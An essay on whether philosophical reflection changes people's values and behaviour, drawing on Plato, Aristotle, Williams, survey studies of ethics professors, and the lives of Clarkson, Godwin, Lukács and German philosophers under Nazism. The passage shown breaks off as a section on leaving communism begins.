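# How philosophical reflection changes people's values and conduct: the human evidence

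## What reflection might do to values, and how one could tell

Ethicists have long asked how philosophical reflection affects the way people live, and psychologists began studying the question fairly recently. Many moral philosophers have hoped that careful reasoning about right and wrong will lead people to hold better values and act on them. Others have suspected that it changes nothing, and some have feared that it does harm by weakening the decent habits people grew up with. The evidence comes from surveys of ethics professors, experiments on students, studies of people who joined or left religions and political movements, and the lives of thinkers who reasoned themselves into unusual positions.

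Suppose a professor of ethics has eaten meat all her life. One year, while preparing her annual lecture on factory farming, she finds that she can no longer answer the arguments against it, and she now thinks that eating meat is wrong. She may stop eating it. She may keep eating it and admit, if anyone asks, that she is doing something wrong. Or she may keep eating it and decide that the arguments were really about factory farms and that her own meat probably came from an animal kept outdoors. If she does stop, the arguments may not be the reason. She could have been losing her taste for meat since her sister gave it up, and would have stopped without the lecture. Reflection may also leave her surer about animals but less sure about everything else, because her parents raised her to think that meat was fine, and if they were wrong about that, she has less reason to trust what they taught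 her about keeping promises or visiting the sick.

Real ethicists have been in some of these positions. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, coined the name "cheeseburger ethicist" for one who agrees that eating meat is wrong and eats it anyway. *Confessions of a cheeseburger ethicist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a utilitarian's account of being one. More than ten weeks after the Oxford ethicist Jeff McMahan first discussed the question with a reporter from Quartz, he said that he was still stuck on it and had been working on self-defence instead. The professor's new belief is fairly common among ethicists. In one American survey, according to The Philosopher, 60 per cent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad.

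Philosophical reflection here means sustained, explicit reasoning about what is right or valuable, using principles, cases and objections. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, define it more loosely as whatever thinking philosophers tend to do when they apply their professional tools to moral issues. The difference matters little for professional philosophers, but it matters more for a student who has attended one lecture.

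A person's values are the things she cares about and treats as reasons for acting. Nobody can observe them directly, so researchers study her normative attitudes (her stated views of how good or bad a kind of act is) and her conduct. Attitude-behaviour consistency is how closely her conduct matches those attitudes, and researchers usually express it as a correlation across many people. Most values are first learned from examples. A child picks them up through upbringing, imitation, praise and blame before anyone offers her a theory of them. Ancient writers disagreed about what reflection does to these values.

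### The oldest answers

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates attacks the common opinion that passion, pleasure or fear can drag knowledge about like a slave. Most people say that they often know what is best but fail to do it because pleasure overcomes them. Socrates gets these imagined opponents to grant that they call things good only because they end in pleasure, and bad only because they end in pain. If "pleasant" and "good" are two names for one thing, then a man who does evil because pleasure overcomes him does evil because the good overcomes him, which sounds ridiculous. He must instead have taken a smaller good together with a larger evil, Socrates thinks, because near pleasures look bigger than distant ones, as near objects do. An art of measurement would have corrected the mistake, so Socrates concludes that what people call weakness is ignorance. On this view, a professor who judges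 that eating meat is wrong but orders the steak does not yet know that it is wrong.

Wang Shouren, a Ming dynasty Confucian, similarly held that a person who knows the truth and does not practise it does not know it at all (quoted in Hou, Ding and Yu, 2022, *The moral behavior of ethics professors*).

Socrates' argument depends heavily on the premise that pleasure is the only good, which Protagoras is reluctant to grant at first. The conclusion is also hard to check, because if failing to act proves that a person did not know, no counterexample is possible. A test needs evidence of a person's beliefs that is independent of her actions. Her stated attitude is the obvious candidate, though Socrates could always reply that people can easily state views they don't hold.

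Aristotle shares this hope in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, but only for students who already have good habits. He writes that a young man is a poor student of ethics because he lacks the experience of life that the discussions start from. A young man also follows his passions, so he gains nothing from lectures whose aim is action. The same is true of an older man with a youthful character. Someone who has been brought up well can see that certain acts are noble or just and can go on to ask why, while someone who cannot see this has no starting point. Aristotle returns to the subject in Book 10, where he says that arguments encourage young people who already love what is noble but are not enough to make most people good. Habit must first prepare the soul to benefit from them, as earth is prepared to nourish seed.

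If reflection helps only people with a good upbringing, the average effect measured across everyone will understate how much it helps those people.

In Book VII of Plato's *Republic* (537-539), Socrates is planning the education of future rulers and warns that people who practise dialectic, or argument by question and answer, tend to become lawless. He compares them to a boy who grows up in a large, rich family, surrounded by flatterers, and believes that the couple raising him are his parents. As long as he believes this, he honours them above the flatterers and obeys them in important matters. As a grown man he learns that they are not his parents, and he cannot find his real ones. Unless he has an unusually good nature, he stops caring about the family and begins to live by the flatterers' standards.

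The adoptive parents stand for the convictions about justice and honour that people have from childhood, and the flatterers for the pleasures that tempt them to act against those convictions. Someone asks a young man what the honourable is, and he gives the answer he learned. The questioner refutes him repeatedly, in various ways, until he thinks that what he called honourable is no more honourable than base. The same happens with the just and the good. He no longer feels bound by what he learned and has not found the true principles, so the only life left to him is the one that flatters his desires.

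What the adopted son learns is true, and Plato thinks he deserves leniency and pity. The harm comes after he has lost one authority and before he has found another. Plato says that boys who have just discovered refutation treat it as a sport, refuting others and being refuted until they distrust everything they used to believe, while an older man would rather look for the truth than contradict people for fun. To guard against this, Plato allows only people of orderly and stable character to study dialectic, and has them start after thirty and continue for five years. Read as a psychological hypothesis, the passage implies that reflection unsettles the young more than the old, and that refutation does most damage where nothing replaces the belief it removed.

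### Williams on losing what one knew

Plato's young men lose convictions that may have been mistaken. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams made the stranger claim that reflection can make people lose knowledge. Moore's *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* (2003) explains this claim and defends part of it.

It depends on what Williams called thick ethical concepts, such as infidelity, which both describe and evaluate. Accusing someone of infidelity condemns her and normally gives people a reason to do something about it. But the accusation is false if she never went back on any agreement. Because the facts can settle such judgments, the judgments can be true, and the people who make them can have knowledge. And because these concepts also guide action, people can use them sincerely only while they share the outlook that gives them their point.

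Williams gives chastity as an example of a concept that modern societies gave up or drifted away from within the past two centuries. On his view, people who used the concept could know that someone was chaste. Then advances in the understanding of human nature or history showed that some of the beliefs behind such concepts were false, and people no longer wanted to think in those terms. They can still understand the concept as an anthropologist would, and can even see that the old judgments counted as knowledge. But they can't make those judgments themselves, and Williams thinks they won't regain that ability as long as they keep the reflection in mind. Moore contrasts this with a juggler who thinks about his hands and no longer knows how to continue, because nothing in principle stops the juggler from reflecting and keeping his skill.

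Critics have raised several objections to the claim. If the concept of infidelity were just a factual description with disapproval added, a person could drop the disapproval without losing any knowledge, but Williams denied that the two can be separated. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, following Samuel Scheffler, doubts that thick concepts are a special class, since consent, well-being and privacy also have plenty of factual content. Moore finds another objection in Williams's book on Descartes, where Williams held that knowledge is of what is there anyway. If so, people should be able to stand back from a piece of knowledge and still have it. Moore replies that one can recognise knowledge without sharing it. We can see that people in 1960 knew that no one had ever walked on the moon, though we can no longer truly make that judgment ourselves. He is more sceptical that the loss is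 irrecoverable. The passage of time prevents anyone from going back to 1960, but it is less clear what would prevent a person from going back to a moral outlook.

Williams was describing what happens to societies over generations, so no survey of individuals directly tests his claim. But if he is even partly right, the fact that someone gave up a value after thinking about it is not good evidence that the value was mistaken.

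### Four models and a fifth

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) reduced the older positions to four models that data could support or undermine. Their paper, *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, is the published version of their 2011 manuscript.

On the booster view, reflection leads people to moral truths they would otherwise miss. These may be general (eating meat is bad) or particular (this remark I am tempted to make would be sexist). These discoveries improve people's conduct, though perhaps only on average, moderately, and in some areas of life.

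On the rationalization view, attitudes and conduct also come to match more closely, but because attitudes shift to fit conduct. Schwitzgebel and Rust use the example of stealing a library book. In the inert version, a person steals the book or leaves it for reasons unaffected by her philosophy, and constructs the justification afterwards. In the toxic version, the bad justification helps cause the theft. She felt inclined to take the book, and would have resisted if she had been worse at finding reasons.

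On the inert discovery view, reflection leads people to moral truths but doesn't change their conduct. The cheeseburger ethicist, for example, discovers the truth about factory-farmed meat through reflection but eats it just as often as she would have anyway. On the epiphenomenalist view, named after the philosophical term for a by-product with no effects of its own, reflection changes neither attitudes nor conduct, however much of it a person does.

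Plato's warning fits none of these models. Toxic rationalization is the closest, but the toxic rationalizer still has principles and bends them, whereas the young man in the *Republic* has lost his. Schwitzgebel and Rust mention that Williams and Annette Baier thought ethical theory can undercut people's intuitive sense of what is right, but don't build a model from the idea. The missing model is destabilization, in which reflection weakens or overturns values a person had held securely. The person may then turn to the life of appetite Plato describes, or adopt a new and much more demanding theory.

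The table shows how, under each model, people who reflect a lot would differ from otherwise similar people. The destabilization row extrapolates from Plato and Williams, and the other rows follow Schwitzgebel and Rust.

| Model | Attitudes | Conduct | Match between attitudes and conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Closer to the moral truth | Better | Closer |
| Rationalization (inert) | Bent to fit existing conduct | No different | Closer |
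| Rationalization (toxic) | Bent to excuse temptation | Worse | Closer |
| Inert discovery | Closer to the moral truth | No different | Perhaps looser |
| Epiphenomenalist | No different | No different | No different |
| Destabilization | Less secure, or far from those of upbringing | More varied, for better or worse | Could go either way |

Conduct alone cannot settle much, since three of the rows have the same entry for it. A close match between attitudes and conduct fits both the booster view and rationalization, so telling them apart requires knowing whether attitudes or conduct changed first. Nobody can measure moral truth, so a survey can show that ethicists judge meat-eating more harshly than chemists do, but not whether the ethicists are closer to the truth.

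Destabilization is harder to detect than the others because it may leave averages unchanged. If reflection leads one professor to give away half her salary and persuades several others to stop giving, average donations could stay the same, and comparing group means would show no effect. To find destabilization, researchers have to measure how widely people differ, or follow the same people over years. Schwitzgebel and Rust call their four models simplistic, and there is no reason a single model should hold for every person or moral issue.

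### Self-report, selection and null results

Asking people is the easiest way to learn what they do, and for some things it is close to the only way. Schwitzgebel and Rust asked about diet and overall charitable giving, which are difficult to observe, and about attitudes, which researchers can mostly learn only from what people say. A questionnaire also covers many kinds of conduct at once. But people misremember and like to look good, and an ethicist who has just called meat-eating wrong has a special reason to misreport what she ate for dinner. The wording of a question can also affect the results. In the American research, ethicists called themselves vegetarian more often than other philosophers did, but they reported eating meat at their last evening meal about as often, according to a passage quoted on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2012). Both answers are self-reports, but the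 question about the last evening meal leaves less room for interpretation.

The order of the questions also matters, because on the rationalization view attitudes follow conduct. Schwitzgebel and Rust asked respondents for their moral judgments first and then about their own behaviour, and the online form had no back button. A few respondents said they would have liked to go back and change their moral judgments.

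A direct measure is a record of behaviour that does not depend on what the person reports, such as an official list of who voted or a count of meals bought. Schwitzgebel and Rust already had such records for some of their respondents, so they could compare what these professors thought, what they claimed to do and what they did. But direct measures cover only behaviour that somebody happened to record, which includes voting but not kindness to one's mother.

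Better measurement does not remove selection effects, which are differences between groups that existed before the experience under study or that come from how the cases were chosen. Ethicists chose their subject, and if it attracts people with a troubled conscience or people who enjoy clever excuses, then ethicists differed from their colleagues before they studied it. Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledge that they assume ethicists reflect on practical moral questions more, or more skilfully, than similar professors do, and that the groups are otherwise alike in whatever affects moral behaviour. If ethicists began worse than average and reasoned their way up to it, a survey would show no difference even though reflection had done a great deal of good.

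Selection also happens when people decide whether to answer. Hou and colleagues, who repeated the survey in mainland China, received replies from 15.8 per cent of the ethicists they contacted, 5.89 per cent of the other philosophers and 5.14 per cent of the non-philosophers. Perhaps the subject interested ethicists more. The few chemists or historians who answer a stranger's questionnaire about morality may also be unusually conscientious, which would make ethicists look worse by comparison. The standard remedy is an experiment in which the researcher randomly assigns people to reflect or to join a control group, so that the two groups are otherwise similar on average. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, describe what they call the first controlled studies of university ethics teaching to find an influence on everyday behaviour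 without relying on self-report.

Then there is the matter of finding nothing. A null result is a failure to detect a difference, and how much it proves depends on the confidence interval, the range of true differences that remain compatible with the data (by convention, at the 95 per cent level). The American survey had replies from 198 ethicists and 208 other philosophers. Imagine that exactly half of each group reported doing some good deed. The observed difference is zero. The margin of error on that zero is

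1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 198 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 208) ≈ 0.097,

so ethicists might really be almost ten percentage points better than their colleagues, or almost ten points worse. Against the 167 non-philosophers the margin is slightly over ten points. For a study of this size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between the two groups of philosophers, the true difference would have to be about 14 points. Correlations are no easier. If attitudes and conduct correlated at 0.3 in both groups of philosophers, the margin on the difference between the two correlations would be about 0.18.

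A null result of this kind is evidence against the view that moral philosophy transforms people. It is much weaker evidence against the booster view as Schwitzgebel and Rust define it, since a moderate improvement in some areas of life could easily be five points. Looking at many kinds of conduct together helps, because a small benefit should push most of the comparisons in the same direction even when no single one is significant. But it helps only so much, because the same professors answer every question and the same quirks of sampling affect all their answers.

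## Thinkers who argued their way to radical positions, 1785 to 1945

Surveys of ethicists are recent, so earlier evidence of how argument changes people comes from individual lives, usually those of people who reasoned their way to unusual conclusions. Thomas Clarkson, William Godwin and Georg Lukács are good subjects because each wrote down both his argument and something of how he came to it.

### Thomas Clarkson and the prize essay

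Clarkson had no settled opinion about slavery when he began to write about it. In 1785 he was a Cambridge graduate in his mid-twenties, a deacon with good prospects in the Church of England. He had won first prize for a Latin dissertation the year before, and people expected him to win again. Peter Peckard, the vice-chancellor, asked entrants whether it is right to make slaves of others against their will. According to Classics and Class' *Is it lawful to make slaves of others against their will?*, Peckard had taken up the abolitionist cause in 1783. He was moved by the case of the Zong, a slave ship whose crew had thrown some 130 living captives into the sea so that the owners could claim the insurance.

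Clarkson told the story more than twenty years later, in *The History of the Rise, Progress and Accomplishment of the Abolition* (1808). He had a few weeks and knew nothing about the subject. He got hold of the papers of a dead friend who had worked in the trade, questioned officers who had been in the West Indies, and then saw a newspaper advertisement for a book on Guinea by Anthony Benezet, a Quaker schoolmaster in Philadelphia. Benezet led him to the reports of men who had lived in Africa or traded there. Clarkson trusted these men because they had no motive to incriminate themselves and had written before anyone was thinking of abolition. The moral argument he built on their evidence was that people are free by nature and rulers hold power only by consent, so no prince has a right to sell his subjects and no merchant can buy that right from him.

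He had expected to enjoy inventing and arranging arguments, but the facts kept him awake, and he slept with a candle in his room so he could get up and write down his thoughts. The essay won. After reading it aloud in the Senate House, he rode to London, and on the way he kept dismounting and trying to persuade himself that its contents could not be true. Near Wades Mill in Hertfordshire he sat down by the road and thought that if they were true, "it was time some person should see these calamities to their end".

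Thomas Clarkson took about a year to move from believing that somebody should act against the slave trade to believing that he should. At first he envied people with seats in parliament and large fortunes. He decided that he could at least translate his essay into English. While looking for a publisher, he ran into a Quaker friend of his family, who introduced him to the bookseller James Phillips. Through Phillips he met people who had been working against the trade for years, though he had never heard of them. In 1786, at a dinner in Kent, he announced that he was ready to devote himself to the cause.

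The next morning he felt uneasy about this and walked into the woods to think it over. He concluded that he could find the information, the allies and the money. The work would take somebody's whole life, and he could think of nobody else who was free to do it. But it would mean giving up his career in the Church and disappointing his family. His other doubts vanished quickly, but he had "a thirst after worldly interest and honours", and he struggled with it for more than two hours before he committed himself to the work.

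Clarkson was soon working sixteen hours a day. He boarded ships in the Thames, interviewed anyone he could find who had been to Africa, and gave his evidence to William Wilberforce, who agreed to raise the subject in parliament. In May 1787 he helped found the committee that ran the campaign. By 1794 he had travelled about 35,000 miles collecting testimony, and his health had broken down. Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807, and he went on to campaign against slavery itself into his eighties.

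Reflection surely had some effect on Clarkson. Peckard chose his subject for him, whereas modern ethicists choose their own, which makes it hard to tell how studying it changed them. If the question that year had been about the intermediate state of the soul, on which Peckard had also published, Clarkson would probably have written a good essay about that and become a clergyman.

Clarkson's decision did not rest on argument alone, though. By the time he weighed it in the woods, he had already made a promise in front of people he admired. He also did not think his reasons had settled the matter. He saw no reasonable prospect of success and believed he had yielded to a higher power. He wrote his account after the campaign had won, and he saw Providence at work in much of it, so hindsight and faith may have shaped how he described the scene by the roadside.

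### William Godwin and the burning palace

Godwin came from Wisbech in Cambridgeshire, as Clarkson did, and did become a minister for a while. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) describes a gloomy childhood in which his favourite entertainment was preaching sermons in the kitchen. His father was a dissenting minister, a Protestant outside the established Church. At eleven Godwin went to live with Samuel Newton, a follower of Robert Sandeman, who taught that God saves or damns people solely according to whether their understanding judges rightly. Godwin held to this creed throughout his training and became a minister in Suffolk. A parishioner there suggested he read the French philosophers Holbach, Helvétius and Rousseau. His beliefs changed, he quarrelled with his congregation, and in 1782 he moved to London, where he became a writer.

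In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), William Godwin held that justice requires people to use their talents, strength and time to produce the greatest sum of pleasure for all beings who can feel it. He gave the example of a fire in the palace of Fénelon, archbishop of Cambrai, where a rescuer can save either the archbishop or his chambermaid. Godwin thought the rescuer should save Fénelon, who is about to write *Telemachus*, because the book will cure thousands of readers of some error or vice, and each of them will go on to do others some good. The rescuer should do so even if the chambermaid is his wife or mother, because being related to him does not make her life worth more to the world. "What magic is then in the pronoun 'my'," Godwin asked, that it could overturn everlasting truth? He added that the chambermaid herself ought to prefer to die. In later editions he replaced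 her with a valet, who might be the rescuer's father.

His other conclusions were just as far from common opinion. He thought that law, private property and marriage enslave the mind by replacing each person's own judgment with rules, and he objected to concerts for the same reason. He expected government to become unnecessary as knowledge spread. Philosophers who now argue for giving most of one's income to strangers rely on a similar impartiality.

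Godwin never faced his hypothetical choice between his mother and an archbishop. His principles came closest to being tested when he and Mary Wollstonecraft, who wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, became lovers in August 1796. She was pregnant by December, and they married in March 1797 after long deliberation about how to reconcile marriage with their principles. She died that September after giving birth.

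Godwin revised his view of private affection in the preface to his novel *St Leon* (1799). He explained the change in *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon* (1801), after the clergyman Samuel Parr had preached against him. There he separated the motive of an action from the criterion that makes it virtuous. He still held that the criterion was the general good, but he now thought he had been wrong to want people to act from that thought too, because parents who simply love their children can do them so much good.

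In the pamphlet, which is online at the Anarchy Archives, Godwin applied this distinction to the fire. A rescuer who saves his father without hesitating may do less good than he could, but we judge people by their whole character, and nobody will think badly of his. A habit of family affection also does good throughout a life, and we have to weigh that good against the loss of one archbishop. Godwin added that someone who saved Fénelon out of cold calculation would be a monster, since great actions need passion. He did not say firmly which of the two to save, but he still thought that Brutus probably did well to put his own sons to death for the Roman republic.

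Godwin had evidently begun to revise his book before he fell in love with Wollstonecraft, though marriage probably carried the revision further. In December 1799 he wrote that he had wanted to modify the relevant chapters for more than four years. That takes the change back to 1795, and he did not renew his acquaintance with Wollstonecraft until January 1796. Godwin did have a reason to date his change of mind early, since by 1799 critics were attacking him from every side. But Thomas, in *William Godwin*, finds him returning to the book within weeks of sending off his novel *Caleb Williams*, which came out in May 1794, and the second edition, which appeared at the end of 1795, already softened some of the more rationalist passages.

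According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin (1756–1836)*, Godwin himself came to blame the Calvinism he was raised in for the errors of the first edition, including its neglect of feeling and private affection. This is plausible. Sandeman's God cared only about correct judgment, and after Godwin gave up that God, he wrote a book in which correct judgment is nearly enough to make people good. Psychologists of religion use the term "religious residue" for values and habits that persist after a person leaves a religion. Reading three Frenchmen changed Godwin's theology, but he kept a way of thinking about motives from his old theology for more than ten years afterwards.

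Godwin concluded from watching his friends that people almost always owe their beliefs to their temperament and the company they keep, and hardly ever to arguments. Many of his friends had supported the French Revolution through the massacres of September 1792, the king's execution and the Terror. They abandoned it only after the spring of 1797, when the bloodshed was over but radical opinions had become unfashionable in Britain. He reasoned that if events in France had changed their minds, they would have changed sooner.

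### Georg Lukács between two essays

Lukács was the son of a rich Budapest bank director and had made his name as a literary critic before 1914. During the First World War he spent much of his time in Heidelberg, in the circle around the sociologist Max Weber. He despised the bourgeois world he came from but belonged to no party, and he drew more on Dostoevsky's novels than on Marx in his thinking about ethics. His first wife, Yelena Grabenko, had been a Russian revolutionary.

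Lukács rejected Bolshevism in "Bolshevism as a Moral Problem", an essay published in Budapest in December 1918. Marx had explained why the workers would win the class struggle, but Lukács saw no sociological law guaranteeing that their victory would end oppression rather than just change who oppressed whom. He considered a world without class rule a moral aim, which socialists could pursue in two ways. They could seize power at once and use dictatorship and terror, trusting that this would be the last class rule in history. Or they could work slowly through democracy, alongside people who did not share their aim, and risk losing sight of it. Lukács thought both courses were morally dangerous. He chose democracy because Bolshevism required a faith he did not have, that good can come out of evil and that people can lie their way to the truth.

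By the middle of that month he had joined the Hungarian Communist Party. His friend, the poet Anna Lesznai, said that Saul had become Paul between one Sunday and the next.

Lukács defended the choice in "Tactics and Ethics", written early in 1919. He still thought that killing was wrong and that a revolutionary would be guilty of it. In December he had compared two ways of pursuing socialism, but now he argued that nobody could avoid guilt by staying out of the struggle. In his view, a person who joins the communists is as responsible for everyone who dies in their cause as if he had killed them himself, and a person who sides against them is just as responsible for the dead of the next imperialist war. People can only choose between these two kinds of guilt, and the right choice is the one that sacrifices the lesser self to the higher idea. He took his example from Boris Savinkov, a Russian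 terrorist and novelist, whose assassin knows that murder is forbidden and commits it anyway, giving up his moral purity for the sake of others.

The communists and social democrats took power in Hungary in March 1919. Lukács became deputy commissar for education, then served for some weeks as a political commissar with a division of the Red Army. At the village of Poroszló, a battalion had fled from the enemy. In interviews at the end of his life, Lukács said that he set up a military court there and had eight of the battalion's men shot in the market square, and that this more or less restored order. The republic fell that August and he escaped to Vienna. He remained a communist until he died in 1971, unlike others who later left and wrote about leaving.

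His reasoning looks like rationalization, since he reached opposite conclusions within weeks from nearly the same premises. Much besides argument was pushing him. The Habsburg empire had just collapsed, the Bolsheviks had been in power in Russia for a year, and he had hated the war and the society that produced it. But he did not invent the argument in December to excuse himself. More than three years earlier, in a 1915 letter to the German writer Paul Ernst, he had suggested that a revolutionary may have to break the commandment against killing and sacrifice his own soul.

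The theory could still have done harm. For most people about to order an execution, the thought that it is wrong is the only thing that might stop them. Lukács had accepted in advance that it was wrong and had decided that it was necessary anyway. He may be the clearest example of Schwitzgebel and Rust's toxic rationalizer, whose justifications help cause what he does, though nobody can know what he would have done at Poroszló without the theory.

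### German philosophers under Nazism

Three lives can show that argument sometimes comes before a radical commitment, but not how often it does, or whether the commitments are usually good. Finding that out requires counting a whole group, including the people who did nothing memorable. Schwitzgebel did this for German philosophers in *Nazi Philosophers, World War I, and the Grand Wisdom Hypothesis* (2020). Critics had told him that his studies of ethicists dealt with trivial matters like library books, and that philosophers might still show greater wisdom on the great moral questions of their time. He calls the second idea the Grand Wisdom Hypothesis, and Nazism is an obvious test of it.

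Schwitzgebel's source was *Heidegger im Kontext* (1993) by George Leaman, which lists every German philosophy professor from 1932 to 1945 and summarizes each one's dealings with the regime. Schwitzgebel took the 179 who already had the habilitation in 1932, the year before Hitler became chancellor. The habilitation is a qualification beyond the doctorate, roughly as demanding as tenure in the United States. Fifty-eight of these philosophers, or 32 per cent, joined the Nazi Party or one of its paramilitary organizations, the SA and the SS. He cites an estimate by Konrad Jarausch and Gerhard Arminger (1989) that between 21 and 25 per cent of all German professors joined the party.

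These figures do not count quite the same thing. The 58 include a few men who joined the SA or SS but never the party, whom the other estimate leaves out. This can't explain the whole gap, since one would have to remove 13 of the 58 to bring the philosophers down to 25 per cent. The denominators may differ too. The 179 include 22 who could not have joined because the Nazis classed them as Jewish, and without them the rate rises to 37 per cent. If the general estimate describes the faculty that remained after the purges of 1933, 37 per cent is the fairer comparison. Schwitzgebel did not separate ethicists from other philosophers, because the division was less sharp then, and some of the 179 were closer to psychologists. He concludes only that philosophers were not especially less likely than other professors to endorse Nazism, and the numbers support that.

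Joining the Nazi party could reflect conviction, ambition or fear. As evidence against fear, Schwitzgebel points to the people he calls coasters, who neither joined nor suffered a severe penalty. They made up about a third of the 157 non-Jewish philosophers. Most belonged to the Nazi teachers' organization, which seems to have been enough to avoid a severe penalty. Coasters were still 30 per cent of the 107 philosophers who went on teaching after 1940, so they were not mainly old men about to retire. Hans-Georg Gadamer rose from lecturer to full professor without joining the party, although he signed a public declaration of support for Hitler.

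But a philosopher in 1933 did not know that he would be a coaster. Of the 99 non-Jewish philosophers who stayed out, 47 lost the right to teach, went to prison or suffered some other severe penalty, compared with only five of the 58 who joined. Joining protected people less than these numbers suggest, because some of the 47 had Jewish wives or political pasts that would have put them at risk even as members. Still, a nervous man could easily have thought that joining would make him much safer.

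Careers also mattered. Party membership seems to have helped with promotion, although at least 14 of the coasters advanced too. Motives could also change over time. Kurt Huber, who taught philosophy in Munich, joined the party in 1940, apparently to advance his career. The regime executed him in 1943 for his part in the White Rose resistance group.

Some of the joiners clearly did more than they needed to protect their careers. No university post depended on membership of the SA or SS, yet 21 of the philosophers belonged to one or both. Schwitzgebel adds those who worked with Alfred Rosenberg, the party's racial theorist, and counts at least 30 on the far right of the movement, or 19 per cent of the non-Jewish philosophers. He suspects the true figure is higher, since others showed enthusiasm only in their writing.

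Martin Heidegger is the most famous of the philosophers who joined the Nazi Party. He joined in May 1933, days after becoming rector of Freiburg University, and gave speeches in support of Hitler. He resigned as rector the following year but remained a party member until 1945. Karl Löwith, a Jewish former student, met him in Rome in 1936 and suggested that his politics came out of his philosophy. As Löwith remembered it, Heidegger agreed and said his political engagement was based on his concept of historicity, the idea that human existence is fundamentally historical. If this is true, Heidegger is another thinker who argued his way to a radical position, but he could just as well have made the decision for other reasons and then given a flattering account of it.

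The journal *Kant-Studien* contains an example of how those reasons could change the way people used a text. Its new editor in 1935 was H. Heyse, a professor at Königsberg, where Kant had taught. Kant had written that he had to set knowledge aside to make room for faith. Heyse borrowed the phrase in the preface to his first issue, proposing to set knowledge aside to make room for a new form of spirit and life, which he connected with the new Reich.

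Knowles, in *Categories of Complicity*, found that the Nazi regime regarded philosophy as ideologically crucial but imposed no single vision on it, and encouraged professors with competing ideas of how philosophy could serve its racial and imperial projects. That freedom later let many of them present themselves to denazification tribunals as "inner emigrants" or even resisters. Their accounts after 1945 are therefore poor evidence of their actual motives.

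If reflection destabilizes people's views, pushing them away from conventional opinion in either direction, philosophers should be overrepresented among both the regime's opponents and its enthusiasts. About a third of the non-Jewish philosophers suffered severe penalties, including one who was executed for resistance and two who died in concentration camps. Schwitzgebel knows of no comparable figures for other disciplines, so it remains unclear whether philosophers were overrepresented among the opponents.

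### Philosophers and the war of 1914

There isn't even a count for the First World War. Schwitzgebel relies mainly on Fritz Ringer's *The Decline of the German Mandarins* (1969), a history of German academic opinion. Ringer found that professors of all political views greeted the war with public enthusiasm and a sense of relief. They thought it had ended party quarrels and brought idealism back to a materialistic country. Philosophers elsewhere seem to have felt much the same. In England, Alfred North Whitehead rebuked his friend and co-author Bertrand Russell for opposing the war and eagerly sent his own sons to fight, one of whom died. Russell lost his academic post and went to prison.

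Public statements in wartime overstate agreement, and Ringer supposed that a few educated Germans had private moments of horror. But the philosophers as a group did not stand out as more clear-sighted than the people around them. Schwitzgebel considers two accounts of how philosophy relates to political views, and thinks both too simple. In the first, people hold their broad political views for emotional and social reasons and cite Kant or Mill afterwards to justify them, so the enthusiasm of 1914 is unsurprising. That enthusiasm would be very surprising under the second account, in which reading moral philosophy gives people a critical distance from their own country.

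Some thinkers did keep that distance, but they acted on it very differently. Lukács loathed the war from the start. When Marianne Weber, Max Weber's wife, told him stories of individual heroism at the front, he answered that the better they were, the worse. Russell's opposition led him to pacifist campaigning, while Lukács's helped lead him to the executions he ordered at Poroszló.

### Remembered for what they did

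People remember Clarkson, Godwin and Lukács because of where their arguments led them. Someone who reads a moral argument, agrees with it and carries on as before leaves no record. Cambridge offered two prizes for each subject in 1785, so someone else may well have spent the same weeks as Clarkson on the same question, but nothing he did afterwards made him famous. A collection of such lives is bound to make reflection look powerful, because they were chosen for their outcomes.

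In the woods, Clarkson went over his allies and found plenty of people who accepted the case against the slave trade. Sir Charles Middleton was busy running the navy's affairs, Bennet Langton was educating his children, Dr Baker had a parish to look after, and nearly all the Quakers had businesses. They gave him introductions, information and money, and some of them went on helping for the rest of their lives, but only Clarkson was about to give up his career. Even though these people agreed with the argument, its usual effect on them was moderate and would look small in a survey.

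The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah raised a different doubt in *The Honor Code* (2010). He claimed that the arguments against duelling, foot-binding in China and Atlantic slavery were familiar long before each practice ended. He thought the change was in honour, meaning people's sense of what entitles them to respect. The British came to feel that slavery disgraced the nation, and British workers came to see it as an insult to labour like their own. Appiah says the moral arguments had not been enough, but not that they were wrong or irrelevant.

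Clarkson's history supports him on the dates. American Quakers had been taking positions against the trade as a body since 1696, and the New England judge Samuel Sewall published *The Selling of Joseph* in 1700. Some acknowledged Quakers in America still owned slaves until 1787. Quakers did eventually act on the argument, even though Pennsylvania owners had to give a thirty-pound bond for each slave they freed. Some owners also paid the people they freed wages for their years of slavery. But Quakers acted as members of a close religious society over about ninety years, which is not much like one person changing his life after finishing an essay.

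Honour also mattered throughout Clarkson's case, though not always in the way Appiah would expect. He entered the contest for honour, but the thought of giving up the honours of a Church career held him back longest.

Yet an argument can circulate in a society without reaching most of the people in it. Benezet had been writing against the slave trade for decades when Clarkson, a prize-winning graduate, was still "wholly ignorant of this subject". He did not hear of the English campaigner Granville Sharp until the spring of 1786. Appiah's claim is about whole societies, not about what happens when a person works through the case for the first time.

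Clarkson relied heavily on evidence with such people. Thomas Powys, a member of parliament, was already friendly to the cause but doubted some of the facts in Clarkson's book because he did not believe human beings could be so wicked. When Clarkson asked which facts, Powys chose the drownings on the Zong. Clarkson immediately borrowed the shorthand record of the trial from Sharp and gave it to Powys. Powys said that if this was true he could believe anything about the trade, and he began handing out copies of the book.

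## Leaving communism and militant movements, 1949 to now

Thomas Powys stopped doubting Clarkson's facts after seeing the record of one trial, but people who belong to a movement can see far worse evidence against it and keep their beliefs. Arthur Koestler, a journalist born in Budapest, joined the German Communist Party in 1931 and soon afterwards travelled through Ukraine during the famine that followed the collectivization of farms. He saw starving people begging at railway stations and accepted the explanation that they were rich peasants who had resisted collectivization and would rather beg than work.

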